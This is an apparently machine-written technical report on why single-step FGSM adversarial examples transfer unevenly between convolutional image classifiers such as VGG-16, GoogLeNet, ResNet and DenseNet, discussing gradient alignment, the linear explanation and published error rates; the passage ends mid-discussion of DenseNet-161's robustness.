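# Why single-step gradient attacks transfer unevenly between ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet and other convolutional networks

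## The attack, the networks and how transfer is measured

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image to make a neural network mislabel it. It computes the network's gradient once and moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount. An image altered to mislead one network often misleads others, even networks of a quite different design. Researchers call this transfer, and how often it happens depends heavily on the pair of networks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five networks trained on the same photographs. Images made with the VGG-16 network fooled the other networks considerably more often than images made with GoogLeNet.

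### The attack

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest probability. Most experiments on uneven transfer use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. The classifiers are convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters over the image or the previous layer's output and produces one grid, called a channel, per filter.

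Training a network means reducing its loss, J(x, y), a measure of error that is large when the network gives the true label y of an image x a low probability. Training computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to lower it. Carrying the same calculation back to the image gives the input gradient, ∇ₓJ(x, y), which shows how the loss changes with each colour value of each pixel. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient has 150,528 numbers. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. If the change is small and makes a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly, the altered image is an adversarial example.

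Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM. With the clipping that later work usually adds, the formula is

x' = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)))

and a program carries it out in this order:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the true label.
2. Compute the input gradient by working backwards from the loss to the pixels.
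3. Replace each number in the gradient by its sign, +1 or −1 (an exact zero stays zero).
4. Multiply the signs by ε, the step size, and add the result to the image.
5. Clip any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest end of it.

With ε = 8 and pixel values from 0 to 255, a value of 127 becomes 135 where the gradient is positive and 119 where it is negative, whatever the gradient's size. A value of 250 with a positive gradient would reach 258, so clipping reduces it to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the method's success to networks behaving almost linearly over such short distances. Their best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet and a photograph of a panda. According to *Tutorial 10* in the UvA DL Notebooks, from a University of Amsterdam course, the network gave "panda" a probability of 57 per cent before the step and "gibbon" over 99 per cent after it.

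Some small differences between FGSM implementations do not matter. For example, Liu and colleagues replaced the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the true label, with log(1 − p). In principle, this does not change a single sign step, because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient. Both losses rise as p falls, so their gradients have the same sign at every pixel.

The choice of goal matters much more. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 ImageNet networks and found that FGSM aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with the attacked network's own gradient. In the rates below, any wrong label counts as a success. Iterative attacks such as I-FGSM split the change into several smaller steps and recompute the gradient before each one.

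### Three scales for ε

Authors state ε on three different scales and do not always say which. A stored image holds whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Software usually divides these by 255 to give values from 0 to 1. Many ImageNet networks then expect normalised inputs, which are calculated by subtracting each colour's ImageNet average and dividing by its standard deviation. On the 0 to 1 scale, the standard deviation is 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Multiplying a normalised ε by about 0.226 therefore converts it to the 0 to 1 scale, and multiplying the result by 255 converts it to grey levels, the steps of the 0 to 255 scale.

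In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, Sen and Dasgupta (2023) attacked ResNet-34, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161 with ε from 0.01 to 0.10. They described an ε of 0.02 as a change of about 1 in the range 0 to 255, which fits only if the inputs were normalised. On normalised inputs, this ε moves a pixel by a little over one grey level, compared with five on the 0 to 1 scale. The code in UvA DL Notebooks supports this reading because it normalises the images before the attack and gives ResNet-34 the same error rates that Sen and Dasgupta report, 19.10 per cent on unaltered images and 93.56 per cent at ε = 0.02.

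Liu and colleagues reported the size of the change as a root mean square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared change in pixel value, on the 0 to 255 scale. FGSM changes every value by exactly ε unless the result is clipped, so the RMSD is close to ε. Their single-step images had an RMSD of about 23.1, roughly four times the largest step in Sen and Dasgupta's experiments. Su and colleagues allowed even larger changes with I-FGSM, up to ε = 0.3, apparently on pixel values from 0 to 1. The table converts these steps.

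| Step | 0 to 255 | 0 to 1 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grey level | 1 | 0.0039 | 0.017 |
| Sen and Dasgupta, worked example | 1.2 | 0.0045 | 0.02 |
| Sen and Dasgupta, largest step | 5.8 | 0.023 | 0.10 |
| Liu and colleagues, FGSM | about 23 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Su and colleagues, largest I-FGSM change | 77 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 in their panda example, which they said was one grey level after GoogLeNet converted the image to real numbers. One grey level is 0.0039 on a 0 to 1 scale, so the conversion must have spread the pixel values over a range nearly twice as wide.

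### Four network designs

In every network here, the image passes forward through the layers to produce class probabilities, and the gradient returns along the same connections in reverse. The networks differ in how these connections are laid out.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, a plain stack of 16 to 19 weight layers. Its convolutions all use 3×3 filters, pooling layers between groups of convolutions shrink the grid, and the last three layers are fully connected. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it: x_ℓ = H_ℓ(x_{ℓ−1}), where H_ℓ is the function layer ℓ computes. The gradient therefore has only one path back to the pixels, through every layer. The backward pass multiplies it by each layer's weights. The activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values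 with zero, and the gradient stops at any unit zeroed this way.

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, which the team entered in the 2014 ImageNet competition. The network has 22 layers with weights and replaces most of the stack with nine "Inception modules". Each module sends its input down four parallel branches. Three end in convolutions of different sizes, 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5, and the fourth pools the input and then applies a 1×1 convolution. The module then joins the branch outputs as separate channels. In the first module the branches contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, 256 in all. During backpropagation, each branch receives the part of the gradient that belongs to its own channels, and the four results add up at the module's input. Some routes are shorter than others, but every route passes through at least one convolution. Szegedy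 and colleagues worried that gradients might not reach the early layers, so they attached extra classifiers to the middle of the network to strengthen those gradients during training.

ResNet has a route around the convolutions. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, built it from blocks that compute y = F(x) + x, where F is two or three convolutional layers and the added x comes through a "shortcut", or skip connection. The derivative of y with respect to x is the derivative of F plus the identity, so the gradient at a block's output reaches its input in two parts, one through F and one copied directly. In the 2015 design the copy is inexact, because a ReLU follows each addition and some shortcuts include a small convolution where the number of channels changes. ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks.

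In tests by He and colleagues, a plain 34-layer network had a higher validation error than a plain 18-layer one (28.54 against 27.94 per cent). Adding shortcuts brought the 34-layer error down to 25.03 per cent. They thought vanishing gradients, which shrink towards zero on the way back through a deep network, were an unlikely cause of the plain network's higher error, because its gradients were of a healthy size. Papers often misreport this reason for the shortcuts. Su and colleagues, for instance, describe ResNets as a cure for vanishing gradients.

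DenseNet keeps earlier outputs instead of adding to them. In *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016), each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, joined side by side: x_ℓ = H_ℓ([x₀, x₁, …, x_{ℓ−1}]). Each layer adds only a few channels. In DenseNet-121, the first block starts with 64 channels and every layer adds 32, so the sixth layer receives 224. During the backward pass, a layer's output receives gradient directly from every later layer in the block. These direct connections stop at the end of the block, where a transition layer (a 1×1 convolution followed by pooling) shrinks the grid. DenseNet-121 has four blocks, so a gradient returning to the first one passes through three transition layers.

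Batch normalisation can be used in any of the four designs. During training, it subtracts from each channel its mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the layer uses stored averages instead of the batch's mean and standard deviation, so it multiplies and shifts each channel by fixed amounts.

ResNet and DenseNet had batch normalisation from the start. VGG and GoogLeNet are slightly older than the technique, and Szegedy and colleagues' 2014 description of GoogLeNet has convolutions and ReLUs without it. The software library torchvision now supplies VGG with and without batch normalisation and GoogLeNet with it, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists the technique as part of GoogLeNet. Su and colleagues call the 2014 network Inception-v1 and its batch-normalised successor Inception-v2. The name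 "GoogLeNet" in a results table can therefore refer to a network with or without batch normalisation. Liu and colleagues used a release for the Caffe library that follows the 2014 design, whereas Sen and Dasgupta used torchvision's version. Since batch normalisation may itself affect transfer, their GoogLeNet figures are not directly comparable.

### Measuring transfer

The network that supplies the gradient is the source, and the network that receives the altered image is the target. In an own-gradient attack, also called a white-box attack, they are the same network. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial images made on the source that the target misclassifies.

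Papers differ in how they report transfer. Su and colleagues give the target's error rate, which rises with transfer, while Liu and colleagues give the target's remaining accuracy, which falls. In Liu and colleagues' FGSM table, the entry for VGG-16 as source and GoogLeNet as target is 8 per cent, which means a transfer rate of 92 per cent. Their tables also come in a "top-5" version, which counts the target as correct if the true label is among its five most probable classes. GoogLeNet's top-5 accuracy on the same images is 21 per cent.

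The choice of test images also matters. Liu and colleagues used 100 images that all five of their networks classified correctly, so every error on an altered image is new. But with so few images, each one counts for a whole percentage point, and gaps of a few points mean little. Su and colleagues drew on 1,000 images and, when attacking a network, left out those it already misclassified. They counted every remaining image in the transfer rate, including those on which the attack had failed against the source. If they applied the exclusion only to the source, some of a target's errors could be ones it would have made anyway. They repeated part of their study on 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, but that part measured the size of change needed to fool each network, not transfer. Resizing an adversarial image to fit another network weakened the attack considerably, so they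 cropped the image or added a white border instead.

At large ε, even random noise causes some misclassification. Liu and colleagues added random noise with about the same RMSD as their adversarial images and found that ResNet-101 still classified 86 per cent of the images correctly, but GoogLeNet only 67 per cent. Because noise alone fools GoogLeNet more often, a high transfer rate onto GoogLeNet is weaker evidence of a good source network than the same rate onto ResNet-101. A fair comparison of two sources therefore uses the same target.

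This report separates how easily a network is fooled by its own gradient from how well that gradient fools another network. In Liu and colleagues' single-step results, VGG-16 misclassified all 100 images made with its own gradient, and GoogLeNet misclassified 98 of its own. ResNet-101, however, misclassified 80 of VGG-16's images and only 59 of GoogLeNet's.

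## The linear explanation of a transferred step

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed FGSM's success to nearly linear behaviour in deep networks, whereas earlier speculation had blamed adversarial examples on overfitting and extreme nonlinearity. They argued that the same linearity makes adversarial examples transfer. Their argument leads to a short formula for how one network's step affects another, which also shows how transfer between two networks can be strong in one direction and absent in the other.

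### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, they raise the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. The score then rises by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ (the L1 norm) is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With n pixel values and an average absolute weight of m, the rise is εmn, so it grows in proportion to n even though the limit on each pixel value stays the same.

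An ImageNet input has 150,528 values. If every weight in a linear model has a size of 0.01, shifting each value by one grey level (1/255 on the 0 to 1 scale) in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by about 5.9. In a two-class logistic classifier, that multiplies the odds by more than 350. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically move the score by about 0.015, which is smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388.

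Over a short enough distance, a network's loss is approximately linear in the image: J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g·η, where η is the change to the image and g is the input gradient. The gradient takes the place of a linear model's weights, so the best change is ε·sign(g) and the predicted rise in loss is ε‖g‖₁. Only experiments can show whether the approximation holds for the steps attackers use. Goodfellow and colleagues expected that it would, because designers choose components such as ReLUs for their nearly linear behaviour, which makes networks easier to train.

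Their evidence came mostly from MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The linear argument is exact for logistic regression. When such a model classified 3s and 7s, a step of ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. They also attacked a maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions. On all ten digits, it misclassified 89.4 per cent of the images made with its own gradient at the same ε. For one digit, they plotted the network's ten class scores as ε varied. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted across a wide range of ε.

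### From one network to another

On this view, the direction of a step matters more than the exact point it reaches. A step raises a network's loss if it has a positive dot product with that network's gradient, and it causes an error if it is also long enough. Many directions have a positive dot product with the gradient, so a step made for one network has a fair chance of working on another.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that networks share directions because each resembles the linear classifier that the same training data would produce, and such a classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data. To test this, they made adversarial digits with the maxout network and gave them to two shallow classifiers, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near learned reference points. When the maxout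 and softmax classifiers both got a digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for the maxout and RBF networks. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of transfer, but not all of it. Their test compared labels rather than weights or gradients, and two classifiers are much more likely to agree by chance on ten digits than on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

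The argument becomes more precise with two gradients instead of one. Let g_S and g_T be the input gradients of the source S and the target T for the same image. S's FGSM step adds ε·sign(g_S) to the image. Leaving clipping aside, T's loss changes to first order by

ΔJ_T ≈ ε · g_T · sign(g_S)

The second dot is a dot product: multiply the two lists of numbers position by position and add up the results. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign, T's loss rises by ε times the size of g_T at that position. Wherever the signs differ, it falls by the same amount. The formula can therefore also take this form:

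ΔJ_T ≈ ε · ‖g_T‖₁ · A

Here A is the share of T's total gradient that lies where the signs agree, minus the share that lies where they differ. A ranges from −1 to 1, and equals 1 when T is also the source.

The rise in the target's loss therefore depends on the size of the target's gradient, how well the source's signs agree with it, and the range over which the target stays linear. The gradient g_T gives the slope only at the original image, so if the slope changes along the way, the true rise depends on T's average gradient over the whole step. The size of S's gradient has no effect because FGSM keeps only its signs. Even when the loss rises, T misclassifies the image only if another class scores higher than the true one, so an image that T classifies by a wide margin needs a larger ε or better agreement.

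### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixel values, with g_T = (3, 1, 1, −1) and g_S = (0.2, 0.5, −2, −0.1). The signs of g_T are (+, +, +, −), and those of g_S are (+, +, −, −).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g_T | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | |
| g_S | 0.2 | 0.5 | −2 | −0.1 | |
| Change in T's loss from S's step, divided by ε | +3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +4 |
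| Change in S's loss from T's step, divided by ε | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2 | +0.1 | −1.2 |

S's step raises T's loss by 4ε, two thirds of the 6ε that T's own step achieves. T's step lowers S's loss by 1.2ε, making S more confident in the right answer. The two gradients have the same sign at three of the four pixels. The attack transfers only from S to T because the remaining pixel, pixel 3, accounts for a sixth of T's gradient but about 70 per cent of S's.

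Researchers usually measure gradient alignment by cosine similarity, the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In this example it is −0.11. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot show that transfer is one-sided, and here it has the wrong sign for the step from S to T. It is the right measure for an attack that moves a fixed distance along the gradient without taking signs. With such a step of length ε, S's step would lower T's loss by 0.39ε, and T's step would lower S's loss by 0.23ε. FGSM gives every pixel equal weight, including those where the source's gradient is tiny, which creates an asymmetry that cosine similarity does not measure.

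### Gradient directions on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues tested the idea of shared directions on ImageNet. They computed the gradients of their five networks on the same 100 photographs and averaged the cosine between the gradients of each pair of networks.

| | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-101 | | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
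| ResNet-50 | | | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| VGG-16 | | | | 0.02 |

They described the gradients as almost orthogonal (at right angles) and took this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, which requires an adversarial change to align closely with weights that different networks share.

The cosines are small, but larger than chance would be likely to produce. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard result that the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has mean 0 and variance 1 divided by the number of dimensions. With 150,528 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.02 is nearly eight standard deviations above the chance mean, and even GoogLeNet's 0.01 with the ResNets is nearly four.

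This comparison treats all 150,528 values as independent, but the gradients at neighbouring pixels and in the three colour channels tend to vary together. That leaves fewer independent values, so chance alone can produce a wider spread of cosines. For example, if every block of 4 by 4 pixels moved as one in all three colours, only 3,136 independent values would remain. The standard deviation would then be 0.018, and a cosine of 0.02 on a single photograph could easily arise by chance. An average of 0.02 over 100 photographs is less likely to arise by chance, because averaging divides the standard deviation by ten if the photographs are independent. Liu and colleagues give only the averages, without the spread between images, so the exact strength of the evidence is unknown. Some real agreement between the networks is still the most likely explanation, because all ten averages are positive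 and the three ResNets agree with one another most.

A small cosine can also have a considerable effect if the step is large. When gradient values roughly follow a bell curve, A is about equal to the cosine. With a cosine of 0.02, Liu and colleagues' step of about 23 grey levels would therefore raise the target's loss as much as a step of half a grey level along the signs of the target's own gradient. That is enough to matter, because slightly over one grey level fooled ResNet-34 on most images in the University of Amsterdam course's test. But it is probably too little to explain the whole effect, since images made with VGG-16 fooled each ResNet at least 75% of the time. The estimate also assumes that the target stays linear over all 23 grey levels.

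These cosines are a poor guide to *uneven* transfer. VGG-16's images fooled every ResNet more often than images from the other ResNets did, although the ResNets have higher cosines with each other than with VGG-16. The cosine between GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 is 0.01 in both directions, yet ResNet-152's images fooled GoogLeNet 85 times out of 100, while GoogLeNet's fooled ResNet-152 only 54 times.

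The same team found much closer agreement between the networks' decision boundaries, the borders at which the predicted label changes. They altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it. On the resulting plane of images, they outlined the area that each network labelled correctly. The five outlines nearly coincided, and all were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. VGG-16's gradient was therefore a short way out of the correct area for the other four networks too, even though their own gradients are typically almost at right angles to it. This result covers only one photograph and one plane, so it is weak evidence about ImageNet in general.

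Liu and colleagues also confirmed Goodfellow and colleagues' observation that networks tend to make the same mistakes. They gave FGSM images made on VGG-16 to all five networks and compared the networks in pairs. When both networks in a pair misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong label 13 to 43 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, out of 999 possible wrong labels. A shared linear classifier could cause this agreement, but the networks may also have been recognising a texture in the perturbation itself. In a related experiment with a many-step attack on VGG-16, "jigsaw puzzle" was the most common wrong label for every network except GoogLeNet, where it came second to "prayer rug".

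### How far linearity extends

A linear classifier labels one unbroken stretch of images correctly along any straight line. Once a step in a harmful direction is long enough to leave that stretch, lengthening it further cannot make the label correct again. ResNet-152 did not behave this way when Liu and colleagues moved one ImageNet photograph along VGG-16's gradient. Its prediction became wrong after a small change, then correct, wrong, correct, and finally wrong as the change grew. A larger ε can therefore undo an error that a smaller ε caused on the target.

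The anemone fish plane also departs from the linear explanation. Moving *against* the gradient at first made VGG-16 more confident in the true label, as expected, but the networks left the correct area much sooner in this direction than in a random one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to nonlinearity. They plotted class scores against the size of the perturbation and found that the gradient's direction changes so much over larger distances that the original direction is no longer useful. VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct area, where it gave a wrong label and the other networks did not. The researchers suggest that such holes may partly explain why very small perturbations fool the source network but rarely transfer.

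More recently, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, measured how quickly the gradient can turn on ImageNet. They added random noise of at most one grey level to each pixel and compared the gradients before and after. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.84 for VGG-16, 0.74 for DenseNet-121 and 0.64 for ResNet-50. A single gradient is therefore a fair guide within one grey level but cannot be a precise one over 23. An unstable gradient also makes the signs of the source model's gradient noisier, which is a separate problem from the target's nonlinearity.

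ReLU networks are made of many exactly linear pieces, which allows a more direct check of the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the line from an image to its FGSM version crosses many of these pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result does refute the claim that the network is exactly linear around the image, but it is weaker evidence against approximate linearity, because a line can cross many pieces while the network's slope along it hardly changes. For the formula above, the change in slope matters more than the number of crossings.

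*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tests an attack on an MNIST network that stays within the region around each image where the network is exactly linear. The attack fooled the source network on 93 per cent of the test images, so this region usually contains an adversarial example. Only 17 per cent of these examples transferred to a second network, compared with 95 per cent for a single gradient step. The examples that transferred well went beyond the region where the linear argument is exact, but they may also have been larger changes, since an attack confined to that region may find smaller ones.

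### Shared directions on digits and malware

Two networks would seldom share an adversarial direction if such directions were rare, so Tramèr and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular directions could fool a network. They used the fact that if a step along the gradient raises the loss by some amount, up to k perpendicular steps of the same length can each raise it by 1/√k of that amount. For example, if a tenth of the full increase is enough to cause an error, up to 100 perpendicular directions can fool the network.

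"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" tested steps with a Euclidean length of at most 5 on MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1. With two fully connected networks, an average of 44 directions per image fooled the source, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the 44 directions fooled the source 99 per cent of the time and the target 89 per cent. With two small convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the source and only about two of these also fooled the target, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63 per cent of the time.

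The same geometry helps explain the ImageNet cosines. Up to 2,500 mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.02 with one gradient, so many sources could have gradients at right angles to one another and each still push the same target slightly towards an error. Transfer is therefore possible even when the source and target gradients are nearly orthogonal, but each source's push is weak, so the length of the step and the target's sensitivity matter more.

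Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries on MNIST and on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps labelled as malware or harmless. For most pairs of models, the distance from an image or app to the nearer boundary was larger than the gap between the two boundaries. In one pair of MNIST networks, the source's boundary lay 1.64 away in the adversarial direction and the target's another 0.32 beyond it on average, so a step of length 5 crosses both. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that a step need only be long enough to transfer. It also means that transfer rates at a very large ε can hide differences between networks that would appear at a smaller ε.

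In another experiment bearing on the idea of a common linear classifier, they shifted images of 3s towards the average 7, and 7s towards the average 3, without using any network's gradient. Accuracy fell from 98 to 39 per cent for a linear classifier and from 99 to 43 per cent for a fully connected network, but only from almost 100 to 76 per cent for a convolutional network. This simple linear shift therefore affected the convolutional network much less than the others. If the difference carries over to photographs, a common linear classifier explains less about transfer for ResNet or GoogLeNet than for the maxout network on which the idea was first based.

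Transfer can also fail between two vulnerable models. When linear and quadratic classifiers were trained on ordinary 3s and 7s, adversarial examples made for one fooled the other more than 60 per cent of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then added a pattern to two central pixels that the quadratic classifier could use to identify the digit but the linear one could not. Small changes could still fool either classifier, but neither classifier's adversarial examples worked on the other. The two had learned to rely on different evidence, so the directions that caused errors in each no longer overlapped.

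### Separating the target's weakness from alignment

A high transfer rate can mean that the source is well aligned with the target or that the target is easy to fool from any direction. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, separated the two. For a step of length ε along the source's gradient, without taking signs, they derived

ΔJ_T ≈ ε · ‖g_T‖₂ · cos(g_S, g_T)

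where ‖g_T‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the target's gradient. The length belongs to the target alone, and the cosine belongs to the pair. Dividing by the effect of the target's own step leaves only the cosine, so the cosine predicts how much of an own-gradient attack's effect survives transfer. In the sign version, A plays this part.

"Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?" (Demontis et al., 2019) adds a third quantity, which is how much the source model's loss on a given image varies when the model is retrained on other samples of the same data. If that loss varies a lot, an attack computed on the source may exploit a quirk of one training run, which another model is unlikely to share.

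They tested the three quantities on MNIST 8s and 9s and on DREBIN, using linear classifiers, support vector machines, random forests and small neural networks with two hidden layers. They trained each type of model in a simple version, with a strong penalty on complexity, and in a more complex one. As targets, the simple versions had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. As sources, they had less variable losses, and their attacks generally transferred better. The cosine between two models' gradients correlated with the fraction of the own-gradient effect that survived transfer, and the correlation was statistically significant. (A second set of experiments, on MNIST and photographs of faces, concerned attacks that corrupt the training data, which work differently.)

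The most easily fooled network is not necessarily the best source of attacks on other networks. Large gradients can make a complex model easy to fool, but its loss can also be erratic, so that attacks computed on it transfer poorly.

These results do not establish the same pattern for ImageNet networks, because the experiments on altered test images used two-class problems and many-step attacks, and included no convolutional networks. Demontis and colleagues also warn that gradient sizes are comparable only between models of the same type. In their MNIST tests, the complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to fool. In neural networks, the gradient of the usual loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of the true label approaches 1, so a very confident network can have a small loss gradient without being robust. Ranking ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet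 by gradient size alone could therefore be misleading.

### Alignment in later experiments

Alignment predicts transfer well in some experiments and badly in others. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared different defences placed in front of the small digit network LeNet and found that the cosine predicted transfer almost perfectly. The setups all shared one classifier, which removes most of the other differences between source and target. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average cosine of only 0.024 between source networks and unseen targets, close to Liu and colleagues' values. A new attack that transferred better raised the average to 0.032.

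Jiang and Chen also found a small change in alignment alongside a large change in transfer. They ran a many-step attack on ResNet-50 with and without randomly resizing and padding the image at each step. Resizing and padding raised the average transfer rate to four other ImageNet networks from 44.0 to 58.6 per cent, but raised their measure of agreement between the source's and target's gradient signs by only about 0.005. They present this result as consistent with, but not proof of, their explanation that resizing averages out noise in the gradient. If the change in alignment caused the change in transfer, alignment matters, but useful differences in it can be too small to show in a table rounded to two decimal places.

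Attacks can also transfer between networks whose gradients are not positively aligned on average. *FlyHack* (2026) compared small convolutional networks with models built on the wiring of a fly's visual system. Convolutional networks of the same size, trained from different random starting points, had an average gradient cosine of −0.08, yet 50 per cent of attacks transferred between them at a fixed step size. The fly models had a higher cosine, 0.14, and a higher transfer rate, 61 per cent. When each attack instead used the smallest step that fooled its source network, the order reversed, with transfer rates of 29 per cent for the convolutional networks and 15 per cent for the fly models. Step size can therefore determine which group appears to transfer better, even though the gradients at the original images do not change.

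*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found no significant correlation between alignment and the damage from transferred attacks (rank correlation 0.20, p = 0.70). The researchers had hoped to explain an asymmetry that they later traced to a poorly fitted substitute model, so this result provides little evidence about image networks.

A shared architecture does not guarantee alignment either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. With a many-step attack limited to four grey levels, images made using the normal network fooled the robust one only 0.4 per cent of the time, and images made using the robust network fooled the normal one 5.6 per cent of the time. Attacks using the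 normal network's own gradient always fooled it. Wang and colleagues also criticise the cosine as a measure for robust networks because it counts every pixel, including the many that these networks barely respond to. They instead replace each gradient value with +1, −1 or 0, using 0 where the network is insensitive, and compare the resulting maps.

Attacks can transfer between networks whose weights are not similar. Gupta and colleagues proved this with two networks that compute the same function but represent the image differently internally. Any change to the pixels affects both outputs equally, whereas a change to one network's internal representation generally has a different effect in the other. They then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, varying only the random seed. Pixel perturbations worked almost as well on the other networks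 as on the ones they were computed for, while perturbations of internal layers mostly failed to transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues' account therefore requires only that the networks' outputs respond in similar ways to the same pixel changes, which is a weaker condition than shared weights.

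## How strongly each network is fooled by its own gradient

The damage done by a transferred step depends partly on the target's sensitivity, regardless of which network supplied the gradient. Attacking a network with its own gradient isolates this sensitivity, because the source and target gradients then have the same sign at every pixel and A equals 1. Sen and Dasgupta ran this test with FGSM on ResNet-34, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161. They did not test transfer, since they never gave an image made on one network to another.

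### Error rates for three networks

Each cell gives the top-1 error and then the top-5 error, in per cent.

| ε (normalised) | Grey levels | ResNet-34 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 0 | 19.10 / 4.30 | 25.26 / 7.74 | 15.10 / 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 83.44 / 43.76 | 82.76 / 49.52 | 79.08 / 33.10 |
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 93.56 / 60.54 | 91.10 / 65.86 | 90.08 / 50.64 |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 96.76 / 74.78 | 95.14 / 77.62 | 94.38 / 65.12 |
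| 0.10 | 5.8 | 96.92 / 77.56 | 95.40 / 79.20 | 94.10 / 66.70 |

Most of the drop in accuracy occurs at the smallest step, ε = 0.01, where all three networks misclassify roughly four images in five. Assuming normalised inputs, this step moves each value by about 0.6 grey levels, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. If Sen and Dasgupta followed the code in UvA DL Notebooks, they also left out clipping, so some altered values fell slightly outside the range of a real image.

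The errors level off beyond ε = 0.05. Doubling the step to 0.10 raises ResNet-34's top-1 error by only 0.16 points and lowers DenseNet-161's by 0.28. At the largest step, the networks still classify between 3 and 6 per cent of the images correctly. A linear network would misclassify these images with a large enough step, so the gradient either changes along the way or is too weak at the starting point to give useful signs.

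Top-5 errors are much lower because the step often promotes a similar class and leaves the true one ranked not far below it. DenseNet-161 classified one photograph of a tiger shark correctly with 99.3 per cent probability. After a step of 0.02, it gave "great white shark" 90.3 per cent, and "tiger shark" dropped to fourth place with 0.6 per cent. That image counts as a top-1 error but not a top-5 error.

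### The test images

Sen and Dasgupta describe their clean error rates as results for the whole ImageNet dataset, but they almost certainly used the set of 5,000 images, five per class, that UvA DL Notebooks supplies. All 66 error rates they report, with and without the attack, are multiples of 0.02 per cent, which is one image in 5,000. If they had used the full validation set of 50,000 images, about half of the rates would end in an odd digit. Their top-5 error for ResNet-34 at ε = 0.02 is 60.54 per cent, one image away from the 60.52 per cent in UvA DL Notebooks.

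These 5,000 images are easier than ImageNet's validation set. Sen and Dasgupta cite an accuracy of 77.8 per cent for DenseNet-161, which is an error rate of 22.2 per cent, but they measured an error rate of 15.1 per cent. Chance would typically shift an error rate measured on 5,000 images by about half a percentage point, so it cannot explain a gap of seven points. The set may include images on which the networks were trained, which could explain the gap.

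### Is DenseNet-161 the most robust?

Sen and Dasgupta concluded that DenseNet-161 looked the most robust of the three. It has the lowest error at every step size, but it also has the lowest error before the attack. The fairer measure is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors:

share lost = (error after the step − clean error) / (100 − clean error)

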